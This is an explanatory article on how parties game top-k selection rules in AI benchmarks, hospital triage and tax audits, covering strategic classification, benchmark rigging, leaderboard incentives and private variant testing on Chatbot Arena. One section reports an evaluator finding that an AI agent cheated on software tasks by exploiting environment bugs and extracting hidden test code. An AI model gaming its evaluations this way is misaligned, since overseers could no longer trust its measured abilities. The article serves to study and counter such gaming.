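# Gaming published highest-score-first selection rules in AI benchmarks, triage and audits

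## What a greedy selection rule is and who can influence it

A greedy selection rule fills a limited number of places by scoring every candidate, taking the one with the highest score, and repeating until the places run out. Hospitals use such rules in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Tax authorities use them to pick returns for audit, and companies shopping for an AI model often start at the top of a public ranking. The candidates, or people acting for them, usually supply part of the information behind the scores. If they know the rule, they can alter that information to get selected or to avoid selection.

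### The rule and its two forms

The rule needs a set of candidates, a score for each, and a budget $k$, which is the number of places, reviews or audits available. Let $s(i \mid S)$ be the score of candidate $i$ once the institution has chosen the set $S$. The rule starts with $S$ empty, repeatedly adds the candidate outside $S$ with the largest $s(i \mid S)$, and stops when $S$ has $k$ members.

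In the simple form the scores are fixed, so $s(i \mid S) = s(i)$ whatever $S$ contains. The institution can then replace the $k$ steps with a single sort and take the top $k$. The score of the last candidate selected is the cutoff, and a candidate's outcome depends only on which side of it their score falls. In the other form the institution recomputes the scores after every choice. Each score is then typically a marginal gain, which is what the candidate would add to the set already selected.

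Once the scores exist, applying the rule only requires sorting them. An official can explain a refusal in a sentence (your score was 7 and the cutoff was 8), and the refused candidate can contest it by pointing out a wrong number. Scoring can be cheap. An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the prevalence of benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers partly to their low cost and reproducibility.

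In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) note two reasons to publish a selection rule: regulation sometimes requires transparency in applications of public interest, and outsiders can often work out a hidden rule from its decisions anyway.

### One example in both directions

Suppose five cases have true values of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and $k = 2$. If all reports are honest, the institution selects the first two, which are worth 17 together. If the fourth case reports 8.5 instead of its true value of 6, the reported order becomes 9, 8.5, 8, 7, 5, and the fourth case takes second place from the case worth 8, whose report has not changed. The selected set is then worth 9 + 6 = 15, a loss of 2 points.

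When the score measures risk and the selected cases are audited, the strategic party (whoever controls some of the inputs and has a stake in the outcome) wants a lower score. If the party in the second case reports a risk of 6.5 when the true risk is 8, the auditors examine the first and third cases. They cover 16 points of risk instead of 17, and the third case gets an audit it would otherwise have escaped.

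A party's distance from the cutoff determines how much it must overstate its score to be selected. In the first version, the fourth case needs a little over 2 extra points and the fifth a little over 3, while the first two have no reason to lie. To displace a candidate worth $d$, a party worth $t$ must report some $r > d$, so the loss $d - t$ is always smaller than the overstatement $r - t$ (here 2 against 2.5). This limit on the damage helps when large lies are hard to tell, but it helps little when they are easy or when many parties lie at once.

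### When a party will change its inputs

Whether the fourth case bothers to report 8.5 depends on what the change costs and what the place is worth. Hardt and colleagues built the basic model of that decision, which they named strategic classification. It has two players who move in order. "Jury" publishes a classifier $f$, a rule that labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). "Contestant" sees $f$ and may then change his input from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. He chooses the $y$ that maximises

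$$f(y) - c(x,y).$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2 to him, so he changes his input only if he can reach an accepted one at a cost below 2, and he picks the one with the lowest cost. If his input is already accepted, he leaves it unchanged. This is his best response, the action that gives him the highest payoff under the rule. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the *changed* input matches the true label of the *original* one. Their example is a school that finds that the number of books in a household predicts a pupil's success and admits pupils on that basis. Books are cheap, so parents can fill an attic with unread ones.

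Jury can plan for this by publishing a stricter threshold. Suppose the true standard is 8, each extra point costs 1, and passing is worth 2. If Jury publishes a threshold of 8, everyone above 6 climbs to it. If Jury publishes 10, only contestants truly above 8 make the climb, so the verdicts are correct again, but qualified people between 8 and 10 must now raise their scores to pass. Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently compute a near-optimal rule for a natural class of cost functions, including those where each state has a price that does not depend on how the contestant got there. For arbitrary cost functions, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

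Two of the model's assumptions matter for triage, audits and rankings. One is that contestants know the rule exactly, which Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, call unrealistic for proprietary systems such as credit scores. The other is that Jury judges each contestant separately and can accept any number of them. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation then does harm only when the contestant is unqualified, because accepting a qualified one is correct even if he manipulated. With only $k$ places, manipulation by a qualified contestant can also do harm. If the third of the five cases reports 8.5, it displaces a better case even if it is qualified itself.

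*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) models selection with a fixed budget. A school has limited capacity and rewards applicants by rank, so each applicant must account for everyone else's effort. The paper proves that in every equilibrium applicants get the same rewards as their ranks before any effort would have given them, even though they may all make an effort. The proof assumes that effort is equally hard for all applicants. The effort is also of a kind that the school values, so applying the result to plain misreporting is an inference. If it does apply, displacement like that in the five-case example requires one party to be able to shift its score more easily than its rivals, or to be more willing to.

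A stronger requirement is that a rule be strategyproof, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Taking the top $k$ of self-reported scores is not strategyproof, since the fourth case can gain a place by misreporting. A lottery that ignores the reports is strategyproof, but it takes no account of need. Payments can also make a rule strategyproof. If $k$ identical items go to the $k$ highest bidders and each pays the highest losing bid, a bidder who wins only by overstating pays more than the item is worth to him. Triage desks and audit offices charge no such price. Raising the threshold to 10 allows for contestants' moves but does not make Jury's rule strategyproof, because contestants still gain by moving.

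### Manipulation, improvement and error

Manipulation here means that a strategic party changes the inputs in a way that alters the score but not the quality, need or risk the designer wants to measure. Such a change counts as manipulation even if it is honest. Buying books to raise a score breaks no rule, and Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules".

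Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true label, whereas improvement changes the label. Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, then applicants who respond by contributing more have improved. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing does not build skill, the extra contributions change only the score. The published rule and the behaviour are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing whether contributing improves skill, which the rule does not specify. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering the causal structure.

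It is sometimes meaningless to sort inputs in advance into causal ones, which are safe to reward, and mere proxies. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that one observed feature can rise for either kind of reason. A test score, for example, can rise through study or through stolen answers. The remedy is to classify what the party did instead of which number changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) do this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*. Their student can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks, and must weight them so that studying is the best use of the student's time.

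A student who studies because an admission rule rewards it is responding to the rule, just as a manipulator does, but in the way the designer wanted. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) criticises early work in the field for treating every such adaptation as gaming. Newer models allow for real improvement, but in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), learning the best rule requires true labels from after the parties have responded, which nobody has before the rule is in force.

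Honest error is different because nobody chooses it, and there is no reason to expect it to favour anyone's interests or to grow when the stakes rise. A nurse who types a temperature of 38.9 instead of 39.8 changes the patient's score without changing the patient's need, and this can damage the selected set as much as a lie would.

### A hard case: training for the benchmark

A developer knows which skills a benchmark samples and trains a model on them. Is that improvement or manipulation?

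Copying test questions into the training data is easy to identify as gaming. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) labels fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the test questions "cheating", but does not count training on other material from the same domain as contamination. Developers check for copies; *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes comparing all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items. Such checks can find leaked questions, but they cannot show whether training on similar questions improved the model's skill or only its score.

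Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried to measure this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They tested 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). For the same amount of computation in initial training, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When every model received the same task-specific training before the test, the gap became small and statistically insignificant. Giving that training only to the older models recreated a gap of similar size. When the researchers rewrote two other benchmarks in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models gained an advantage they had not shown before, which suggests that the advantage comes more from practice with the format than from memorised answers.

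It is tempting to conclude that the newer models' lead was empty. I don't think the experiment goes that far.

The mathematical preparation included about 600,000 examples, enough to have taught the older models some actual mathematics. If two models perform equally well after the same preparation, it may still have taught them something.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a preparation that teaches much less. Each model got one example with its answer, then practised on the benchmark's questions without the answers, earning a reward when its answer matched the one it gave most often. In published results, fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by 27 points on average. After the preparation, the lead almost disappeared, so the original model probably had most of the skill already. One exception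 was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a version trained on a stronger model's output, which kept its advantage. The main experiments used small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in the largest systems.

If a model keeps its lead after all the models receive the same preparation, that is good evidence of improvement. When the lead disappears after preparation that adds almost no new content, it mostly reflected a higher score without greater skill. I would call that manipulation because of its effect, even though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist that the practice "is not a malpractice" and the developer may not have intended to manipulate anything. The answer also depends on what the benchmark is for. If a buyer wants a model that can handle multiple-choice questions without further preparation, familiarity with the format is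 part of the model's quality.

### Scores that come from comparisons

Some rankings have no answer key. An arena is a leaderboard that ranks AI models from users' votes between two anonymous answers. The best known, Chatbot Arena, had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues. Counting each model's share of wins would be unfair, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, because a win over a weak opponent would count as much as a win over a strong one. The operators use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model that gives each competitor $i$ a single strength $\gamma_i > 0$ and sets

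$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

A model of strength 3 therefore beats a model of strength 1 with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The operators find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then rank the models by strength.

Because the operators estimate all the strengths together, a model's score depends partly on how its opponents fared against others, and it can change after votes that didn't involve the model. The formula also assumes one consistent order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as the case where the formula fails, since no set of strengths can reproduce a cycle. An arena becomes a greedy selection rule only when buyers or journalists take the top few names and ignore the rest.

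### The inputs a party may control

Reported values are only the most obvious way in. The table gives examples of five kinds of input in each setting.

| Input | AI model ranking | Triage queue | Audit sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported values | A developer's own test results | Symptoms as the patient describes them | Declared income and deductions |
| Number of entries | Several versions of one model | Repeated referrals for one patient | One business split into several filers |
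| Comparison data | Votes between two answers | Other patients' recorded urgency | Figures from similar firms |
| Timing | The date a model enters | The moment of assessment | The period in which a sale appears |
| Evidence supplied | The model version offered for testing | Notes and test results | Receipts and contracts |

How much any of these helps depends on whether the institution checks it against independent evidence. The person in control is often someone other than the candidate, such as the doctor who writes a referral, the accountant who prepares a tax return, or the stranger who casts a vote. A party can also affect whether it is selected without changing its own score, because the cutoff is another candidate's score. In the five-case example, anyone who can push the second case's score below 7 gets the third case selected, even if the third case is reported honestly.

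## Raising a score without raising what it measures

### Who finds it worth paying

Suppose a party's true score is $q$, the cutoff is $c$, and each extra point costs the party $a$. If a place is worth $V$, the party gains by climbing to the cutoff only when $a(c-q) < V$. The candidates who will pay are therefore those with

$$c - \frac{V}{a} < q < c,$$

a band just below the cutoff. Candidates above the line already have a place, and for those far below it the climb costs more than the prize. With a cutoff of 8 and a prize of 1, a party that pays 2 per point will climb from anywhere above 7.5. One that pays 0.5 per point will climb from anywhere above 6.

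The same arithmetic gives the highest score a party can afford, $q + V/a$. Suppose two AI models compete for a single place worth 1 to either developer. Model A has a quality of 8 and its developer pays 2 per extra point, so A can reach 8 + 1/2 = 8.5 before the cost exceeds the prize. Model B has a quality of 7, but its developer pays 0.5 per extra point, perhaps because it has spare computing power or a large stock of exam-style questions, so B can reach 7 + 1/0.5 = 9. B's developer can spend about 0.75 to score just over 8.5, which A's developer can't afford to beat, and keep a profit of about 0.25. Buyers then get a model with a quality of 7 instead of 8.

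If each point cost both developers the same, A's ceiling would always be one point above B's, however low that cost was. The better model loses its place here because points cost its developer more.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

The earlier result from Liu and colleagues, that effort leaves everyone's reward unchanged, also depends on effort being equally hard for every applicant. In their model, an applicant's score is skill multiplied by an increasing function of effort. If one applicant finds a score of $v$ worth the effort, anyone more skilled can reach $v$ with less effort and will aim at least as high, so no one overtakes a more skilled applicant.

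They still pay, though. Liu and colleagues write each applicant's welfare as the chance of admission minus the cost of effort. The school can admit only a fixed share $\rho$ of applicants, so average welfare is

$$\rho - \text{average cost of effort}.$$

No amount of effort raises $\rho$, so the applicants as a group can only lose by competing. In the paper's setting, the school and society still benefit, because effort raises real scores and both value those. If the effort goes into manipulation, nobody benefits. Manipulation can therefore waste a great deal of money even when the ranking comes out in the right order.

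Liu and colleagues also examine how the school's choice of admission rule affects who benefits. Among policies with only two admission probabilities, admitting strictly from the top gives the school the highest-scoring intake but pressures applicants to make burdensome efforts. Adding chance to admissions relieves that pressure but lowers the intake's scores. The paper's closest parallel to models A and B is the case where one group has better access to resources than another. In that case, rules that are better for the school widen the welfare gap between the groups and lower the disadvantaged group's chance of admission.

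### Choosing which benchmark tasks to train on

An AI benchmark usually combines many tasks into one ranking, so a developer who wants a higher rank must decide which tasks to focus on. The most direct method is to train a model on the benchmark's own datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tasks a developer must do this for to bring a chosen model to first place.

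A benchmark can be modelled as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task's vote is its ranking of the models by score. Training a model on a task moves that model up the task's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order relative to each other. Researchers who study voting call this shift bribery, in which someone pays voters to move a favoured candidate up their rankings. In the version that matches benchmark training, prices are all-or-nothing. The developer either pays a fixed cost for a task or leaves it alone, and once it has paid, it may as well move the model to the top of that task's ranking.

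How much a developer gains by training on a task depends on the rule that combines the task scores. Under the arithmetic mean, the developer starts with the tasks where training could add the most points. If the model trails the leader by an average of $\Delta$ over $m$ tasks, the gains must total $m\Delta$ to catch the leader. Under the Borda count, the top model on a task among $n$ models gets $n-1$ points, the next gets $n-2$, and so on down to zero. If no two models tie on a task, this gives the same ranking as the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

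Suppose 20 models take 10 tasks, each scored out of 100. The leader scores 68 and comes first on every task, while our model scores 60 and comes tenth. Under the mean, our model needs 80 more points in total to tie, which it can get from perfect scores on two tasks. Under the Borda count, it trails by 9 points per task, or 90 in all. Coming first on a task gains it 9 points and takes 1 from the leader, closing the gap by 10, so it must come first on nine tasks to tie.

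Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate. This gives only weak protection against gaming, because the result concerns the hardest possible cases and the exact minimum, and a developer can settle for a plan that takes slightly more effort. When every task takes equal effort, a known fast algorithm for shift bribery never uses more than 1.5 times the minimum number of tasks, plus one, so if 10 tasks would do, it finds a plan with at most 16. Real benchmarks are also small. A suite of 24 tasks has about 16.8 million subsets, few enough for a computer to try them all. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum for thousands of models with ordinary optimisation software. Under the arithmetic mean with equal effort per task, a developer can find the minimum by sorting a list of tasks.

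The number of tasks needed to promote a model is a better guide to how exposed a benchmark is, since each extra task requires more training and adds another chance of detection. Gordienko and colleagues calculated this number for every model in two suites. The first was MMLU, which has 57 subjects, with scores for 22 models from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. The second was BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models from a public leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Besides the mean and the mean win rate, they tried ranking by median score and by pairwise majority, under which the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks.

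| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU: subjects needed by the median model (of 57) | BBH: tasks needed by the median model (of 24) | BBH: models that five tasks or fewer can put first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49% |

Strong contenders matter more than the typical model, which has no realistic hope of first place on a list of 4,507 and little reason to try. The mean win rate looks far safer for the typical model, but strong contenders need few tasks under any rule. The last column shows the share of models within easy reach of the top, which is only half a percentage point lower under the mean win rate than under the arithmetic mean, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference is clearer with a limit of ten tasks, where 3% of BBH models could reach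 first place under the mean win rate, compared with 19% under the arithmetic mean.

These counts also assume that training raises the model to a perfect score on every chosen task without lowering its scores on others. In practice, leaked data may help only partly and may lower scores on other tasks, so real manipulation would usually need more tasks than the table shows. However, the table covers only reaching first place, and if a buyer shortlists the top five, a developer only has to reach fifth, which is easier.

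Switching every benchmark to the mean win rate would have its own drawback, because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list, so adding or removing some can reorder the rest. Partly for that reason, HELM, which began with the mean win rate, used mean scores for its Capabilities leaderboard in 2025.

### A contest with no resting point

Gordienko and colleagues hold the rivals still while one developer trains. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, let all the developers move. The operator of the leaderboard goes first and publishes the way it will test models. The developers, who know each other's underlying capabilities, then decide at the same time how much benchmark-specific training to add. A developer whose model finishes in rank $r$ after effort $e$ receives

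$$R_r - c(e),$$

where $R_r$ is the reward for that rank and $c$ is the cost of effort. More capable models score higher for the same effort, and extra training brings smaller and smaller gains. A further assumption is that catching a stronger model takes at least as much additional training at high scores as at low ones.

Chen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. They prove that if one exists, it ranks the models by true capability and no developer does any extra training. The last-placed developer gains nothing from extra training that doesn't lift it past anyone, so it stops. The developer above it then has no challenger to hold off and can stop too, and so on up to the top.

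That is reassuring until one asks whether everyone would really stay at zero. They will only if, for every neighbouring pair, overtaking costs at least as much as it brings in:

$$c(e_r) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r,$$

where $e_r$ is the smallest effort that takes the model in rank $r$ past the one above it. If a single pair fails this test, there is no equilibrium.

Models A and B fail it. If neither developer has made any effort, B's developer can pass A by spending a little over 0.5 and win a prize worth 1. Suppose B's developer raises its score to 8.01. A's developer can respond with 8.02 by spending only 0.04, B's can respond with 8.03, and so on up to 8.5, where A's developer gives up and stops spending. B's developer is now spending on half a point it no longer needs, so it drops back to 8.01 and the cycle can start again.

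Large jumps in reward between neighbouring ranks cause gaming. (One sentence in the paper attributes it to rewards that are too flat, but the theorem and the discussion after it support the opposite conclusion.) A rule that rewards only the top $k$ puts the entire reward into one jump at the cutoff, so competition is strongest there. If rewards decline smoothly down the list, overtaking one competitor earns less. The risk is also greater when models have nearly equal scores, as on old benchmarks that most models can answer and new ones that almost none can.

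Chen and colleagues' theorem says that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, in which each developer settles on one level of effort. They describe the result without that restriction, but the theorem leaves open equilibria in which developers choose at random among several levels. It also assumes that scores contain no noise and that developers know how good their rivals are. It does show how sensible developers might keep spending on small leads indefinitely without breaking any rule.

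Ranking rules may also do harm by changing what developers choose to build. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines how leaderboards based on people's preferences coordinate firms' incentives and so affect the diversity of models. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan (2026) in which ranking by standard win rate can push producers towards similar products, while some weighted versions encourage them to specialise. If so, resistance to manipulation shouldn't be the only reason for choosing a rule.

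### Training every model before the test

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the operator gives every model the same amount of benchmark-specific training before measuring it. Zhang and colleagues suggested the procedure in 2025 to make rankings more consistent, and it uses the same idea as the equal-preparation experiments described earlier. Chen and colleagues ask how knowing about it in advance changes developers' incentives.

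The common dose of training works through diminishing returns. A little private training can make a large difference to a model that has never seen the format, but it adds very little once the operator has trained the model on thousands of examples. Overtaking another model therefore takes more private training as the common dose grows, and a large enough dose can satisfy the condition for every pair. Doing no extra training is then an equilibrium, and the resulting scores rank the models correctly.

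To see how much common training is needed, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They treated size as a stand-in for capability. With no common training, 18 additional steps, or 144 examples, were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common training, changing it took at least 384,668 additional steps.

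The figure of 384,668 steps was extrapolated from curves fitted to much shorter runs, so it is better evidence that overtaking becomes very hard than of exactly how hard. The paper also estimates a minimum dose of about 4 units of common training for the pair of models that is hardest to keep in order and a reward worth 1,000 units of effort. That estimate is also rough, because the formula determines it only up to a constant factor and the reward is an invented number.

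Operators would also have to pay for the training and get permission and technical access to train models that companies normally offer only through their own servers. A developer could object that the test no longer measures what customers get. Chen and colleagues concede that the procedure may make it harder to distinguish a model's general ability from its capacity to adapt during evaluation, which matters most to a buyer who plans to use the model as delivered.

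### When the tested system finds the shortcut

In all these models, a developer decides to spend money on a better score. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running code and using other software, can also inflate its score during the test without anyone planning it.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time, not how long the AI runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

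METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated on the same agent software. It adds that the instructions and task wording can also affect this rate.

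The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of what the model can do.

None of the treatments shows whether the model could have done the task honestly. Marking an attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't, and marking it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating.

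If a rule picks the model with the highest score, how the evaluator scores cheating could decide which one is chosen. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate would put the model far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based that on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared with it.

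Tune-before-test offers little help here because it removes the advantage of private preparation, whereas this distortion came from flaws in the test environment. Correcting it would require better isolation and closer inspection of the runs. The cost model also fits poorly. Once an AI model tends to look for such shortcuts, each one may take no effort or money from its developer, who may not even want the inflated score.

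### Setting weights with manipulation in mind

When a score combines several features of a person or a case, the institution can give less weight to features that are easy to fake. Dropping those features altogether could discard useful information. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, estimate how hard each feature is to change and set its weight accordingly.

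With a single feature the logic is short. Let a person's natural behaviour be $x$ and let the rule pay $\beta$ for each unit of it. If shifting the behaviour by $d$ costs $\frac{1}{2}cd^2$, the person gains most by choosing $d = \beta/c$, so the institution will observe

$$x + \frac{\beta}{c}.$$

Ordinary statistical training picks the $\beta$ that best fits $x$, while the strategy-robust method picks the one that best fits $x + \beta/c$, the behaviour the rule will produce.

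If $c$ is the same for everybody, everyone shifts by the same amount, and the institution can correct for it by subtracting a constant. As in the equal-cost case, people waste plenty of effort but accuracy doesn't suffer. When $c$ differs between people, a high value on a feature can mean either a suitable person or a skilled manipulator, and the method usually reduces the weight on that feature. But if the people the institution wants to select find a behaviour easiest to change, manipulation is itself a useful signal and the weight may go up.

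In the researchers' simulation, a standard rule's average squared error rose from 0.27 on the original data to 3,961 once people responded to the rule. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to 626, but it rose to 4,332 in the next round, and the process never settled. The strategy-robust rule fitted the original data worse, with an error of 9.16, but its error was only 1.94 when people responded. The researchers chose the costs in this simulation, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

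They then tested the method in Kenya, where lenders commonly use records of phone use to decide who gets a small loan. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and asked them to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded over 1,000 indicators of behaviour, such as the number and length of calls. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead.

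During the early weeks, some participants received a flat payment, which showed their natural behaviour. Others were offered money for a particular behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call up to a limit of 250. The researchers randomly varied the behaviour and the payment to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

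In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners, for example. The researchers randomly assigned participants either a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, each using at most three behaviours. They told some participants only what the prize was for. They showed others the rule's exact weights and gave them a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn.

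Across the targets, the strategy-robust rules classified people more accurately than the standard ones. Revealing the weights reduced the performance of the standard rules by 17% on average and that of the strategy-robust rules by 6%. The researchers estimate that switching from rules designed to stay secret to rules designed to be published would reduce performance by less than 8%, a modest loss given that lenders usually rely on secrecy.

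The percentages start from a low base, however. Phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the differences between participants in income or intelligence, so even the better rule predicted both poorly. The evidence that participants manipulated the income rule is also noisy. Those who saw the weights made about 14 more outgoing calls a week, which the rule rewarded, but the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

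The trial also had no fixed number of places, so one participant's success didn't deprive another of a reward. It therefore measured classification errors, not the displacement that happens when only $k$ candidates can win. Higher stakes could also change how hard it is to game the rule, because people who stand to get a large loan have more reason to learn the tricks or pay someone who knows them.

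An institution copying the method would first need its own estimates of those costs. Björkegren and colleagues got theirs by paying people to change how they used their phones, which was harmless. A hospital could not reasonably pay patients to exaggerate their symptoms, so it would have to use past records, where manipulation is much harder to distinguish from real need.

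## Submitting many versions of the same model

A party can also raise its score without changing its behaviour, by being measured several times and keeping the best result. This works on any score that contains random error. AI arenas are the best-documented case. Their scores come from a limited number of votes, and one developer can enter many models.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

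Suppose a developer enters $N$ identical copies of a model whose true score is $q$. Copy $i$ receives the score $q + \sigma\varepsilon_i$. The $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard error, the typical size of the random error. If the developer keeps only the highest score, its expected value is

$$q + \sigma e_N,$$

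where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ such draws. A single entry is right on average, since $e_1 = 0$. For 3 copies $e_N$ is about 0.85, for 10 it is 1.54 and for 27 it is 2.0. With a standard error of 6 points, 27 copies add about 12 points to the score of a model that hasn't changed.

Each copy's score is unbiased, so all the bias comes from picking the highest. With 10 copies, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all of them score below the model's true score, so the highest is almost certainly too high. The first few copies raise the expected highest score the most. Going from 1 copy to 3 adds 0.85 standard errors, while going from 10 to 27 adds less than half of one.

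These figures assume that the copies are identical and that their errors are independent, normal and equally large. Independence is doubtful in an arena, because the operators estimate all the strengths together and the copies face many of the same opponents. An error that all the copies share doesn't affect which one scores highest, so it adds nothing to the expected gain. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 removes about 29% of it. Collecting more votes also reduces the gain, but it takes four times as many votes to halve the standard error and therefore the gain.

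The same calculation applies outside AI. If three doctors independently rate a patient's urgency and only the highest rating reaches the queue, the patient's score will be 0.85 standard errors too high on average.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examines how common this was at Chatbot Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles (votes between two answers), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers had entered many unreleased versions under codenames. A provider could see how each version scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

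The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google in a sample of battles collected between January and March 2025. Meta's were all tested in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and it had 16 more on the arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images. The researchers saw no private entries from academic laboratories. They had no access to the private scores, so the counts show that Meta could pick a lucky result, but not how much it gained.

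To measure the gain, the researchers submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 (+21/−22) and 1069 (+19/−23). If those are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. The 17-point gap is therefore ordinary noise, but it was large enough for four other models to rank between the two copies.

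They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, more than chance usually produces, although the paper describes the two scores as the extremes of the observed scores.

The simulations are harder to interpret. The first tracks the best score in a family of variants averaging 1200 as the number of variants grows. The paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. A second simulation shows a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several versions and choose the best-scoring one.

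Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began after Cohere's model seemed to appear in too few battles.

### The operators' reply

LMArena, as the arena's operators then called themselves, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denied favouring anyone, saying that every provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed and that large laboratories submitted more because they build more models. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The absence of academic entries fits either account, since an academic laboratory may not have known about the option or may have had only one model to test.

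The charge of an "unstated policy" is partly right. LMSYS (2024), the group that first ran the arena, had published rules in March 2024 under which it tested unreleased models, shared the results privately and let providers withdraw, so the private testing was public knowledge. The rules were less clear about whether providers could test several variants at once. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly, and the statement now appears in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

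LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. LMArena objected that the researchers had drawn scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen spread, and that this spread determined the result. The paper now describes generating battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, but this method still requires an assumption about how much the variants differ.

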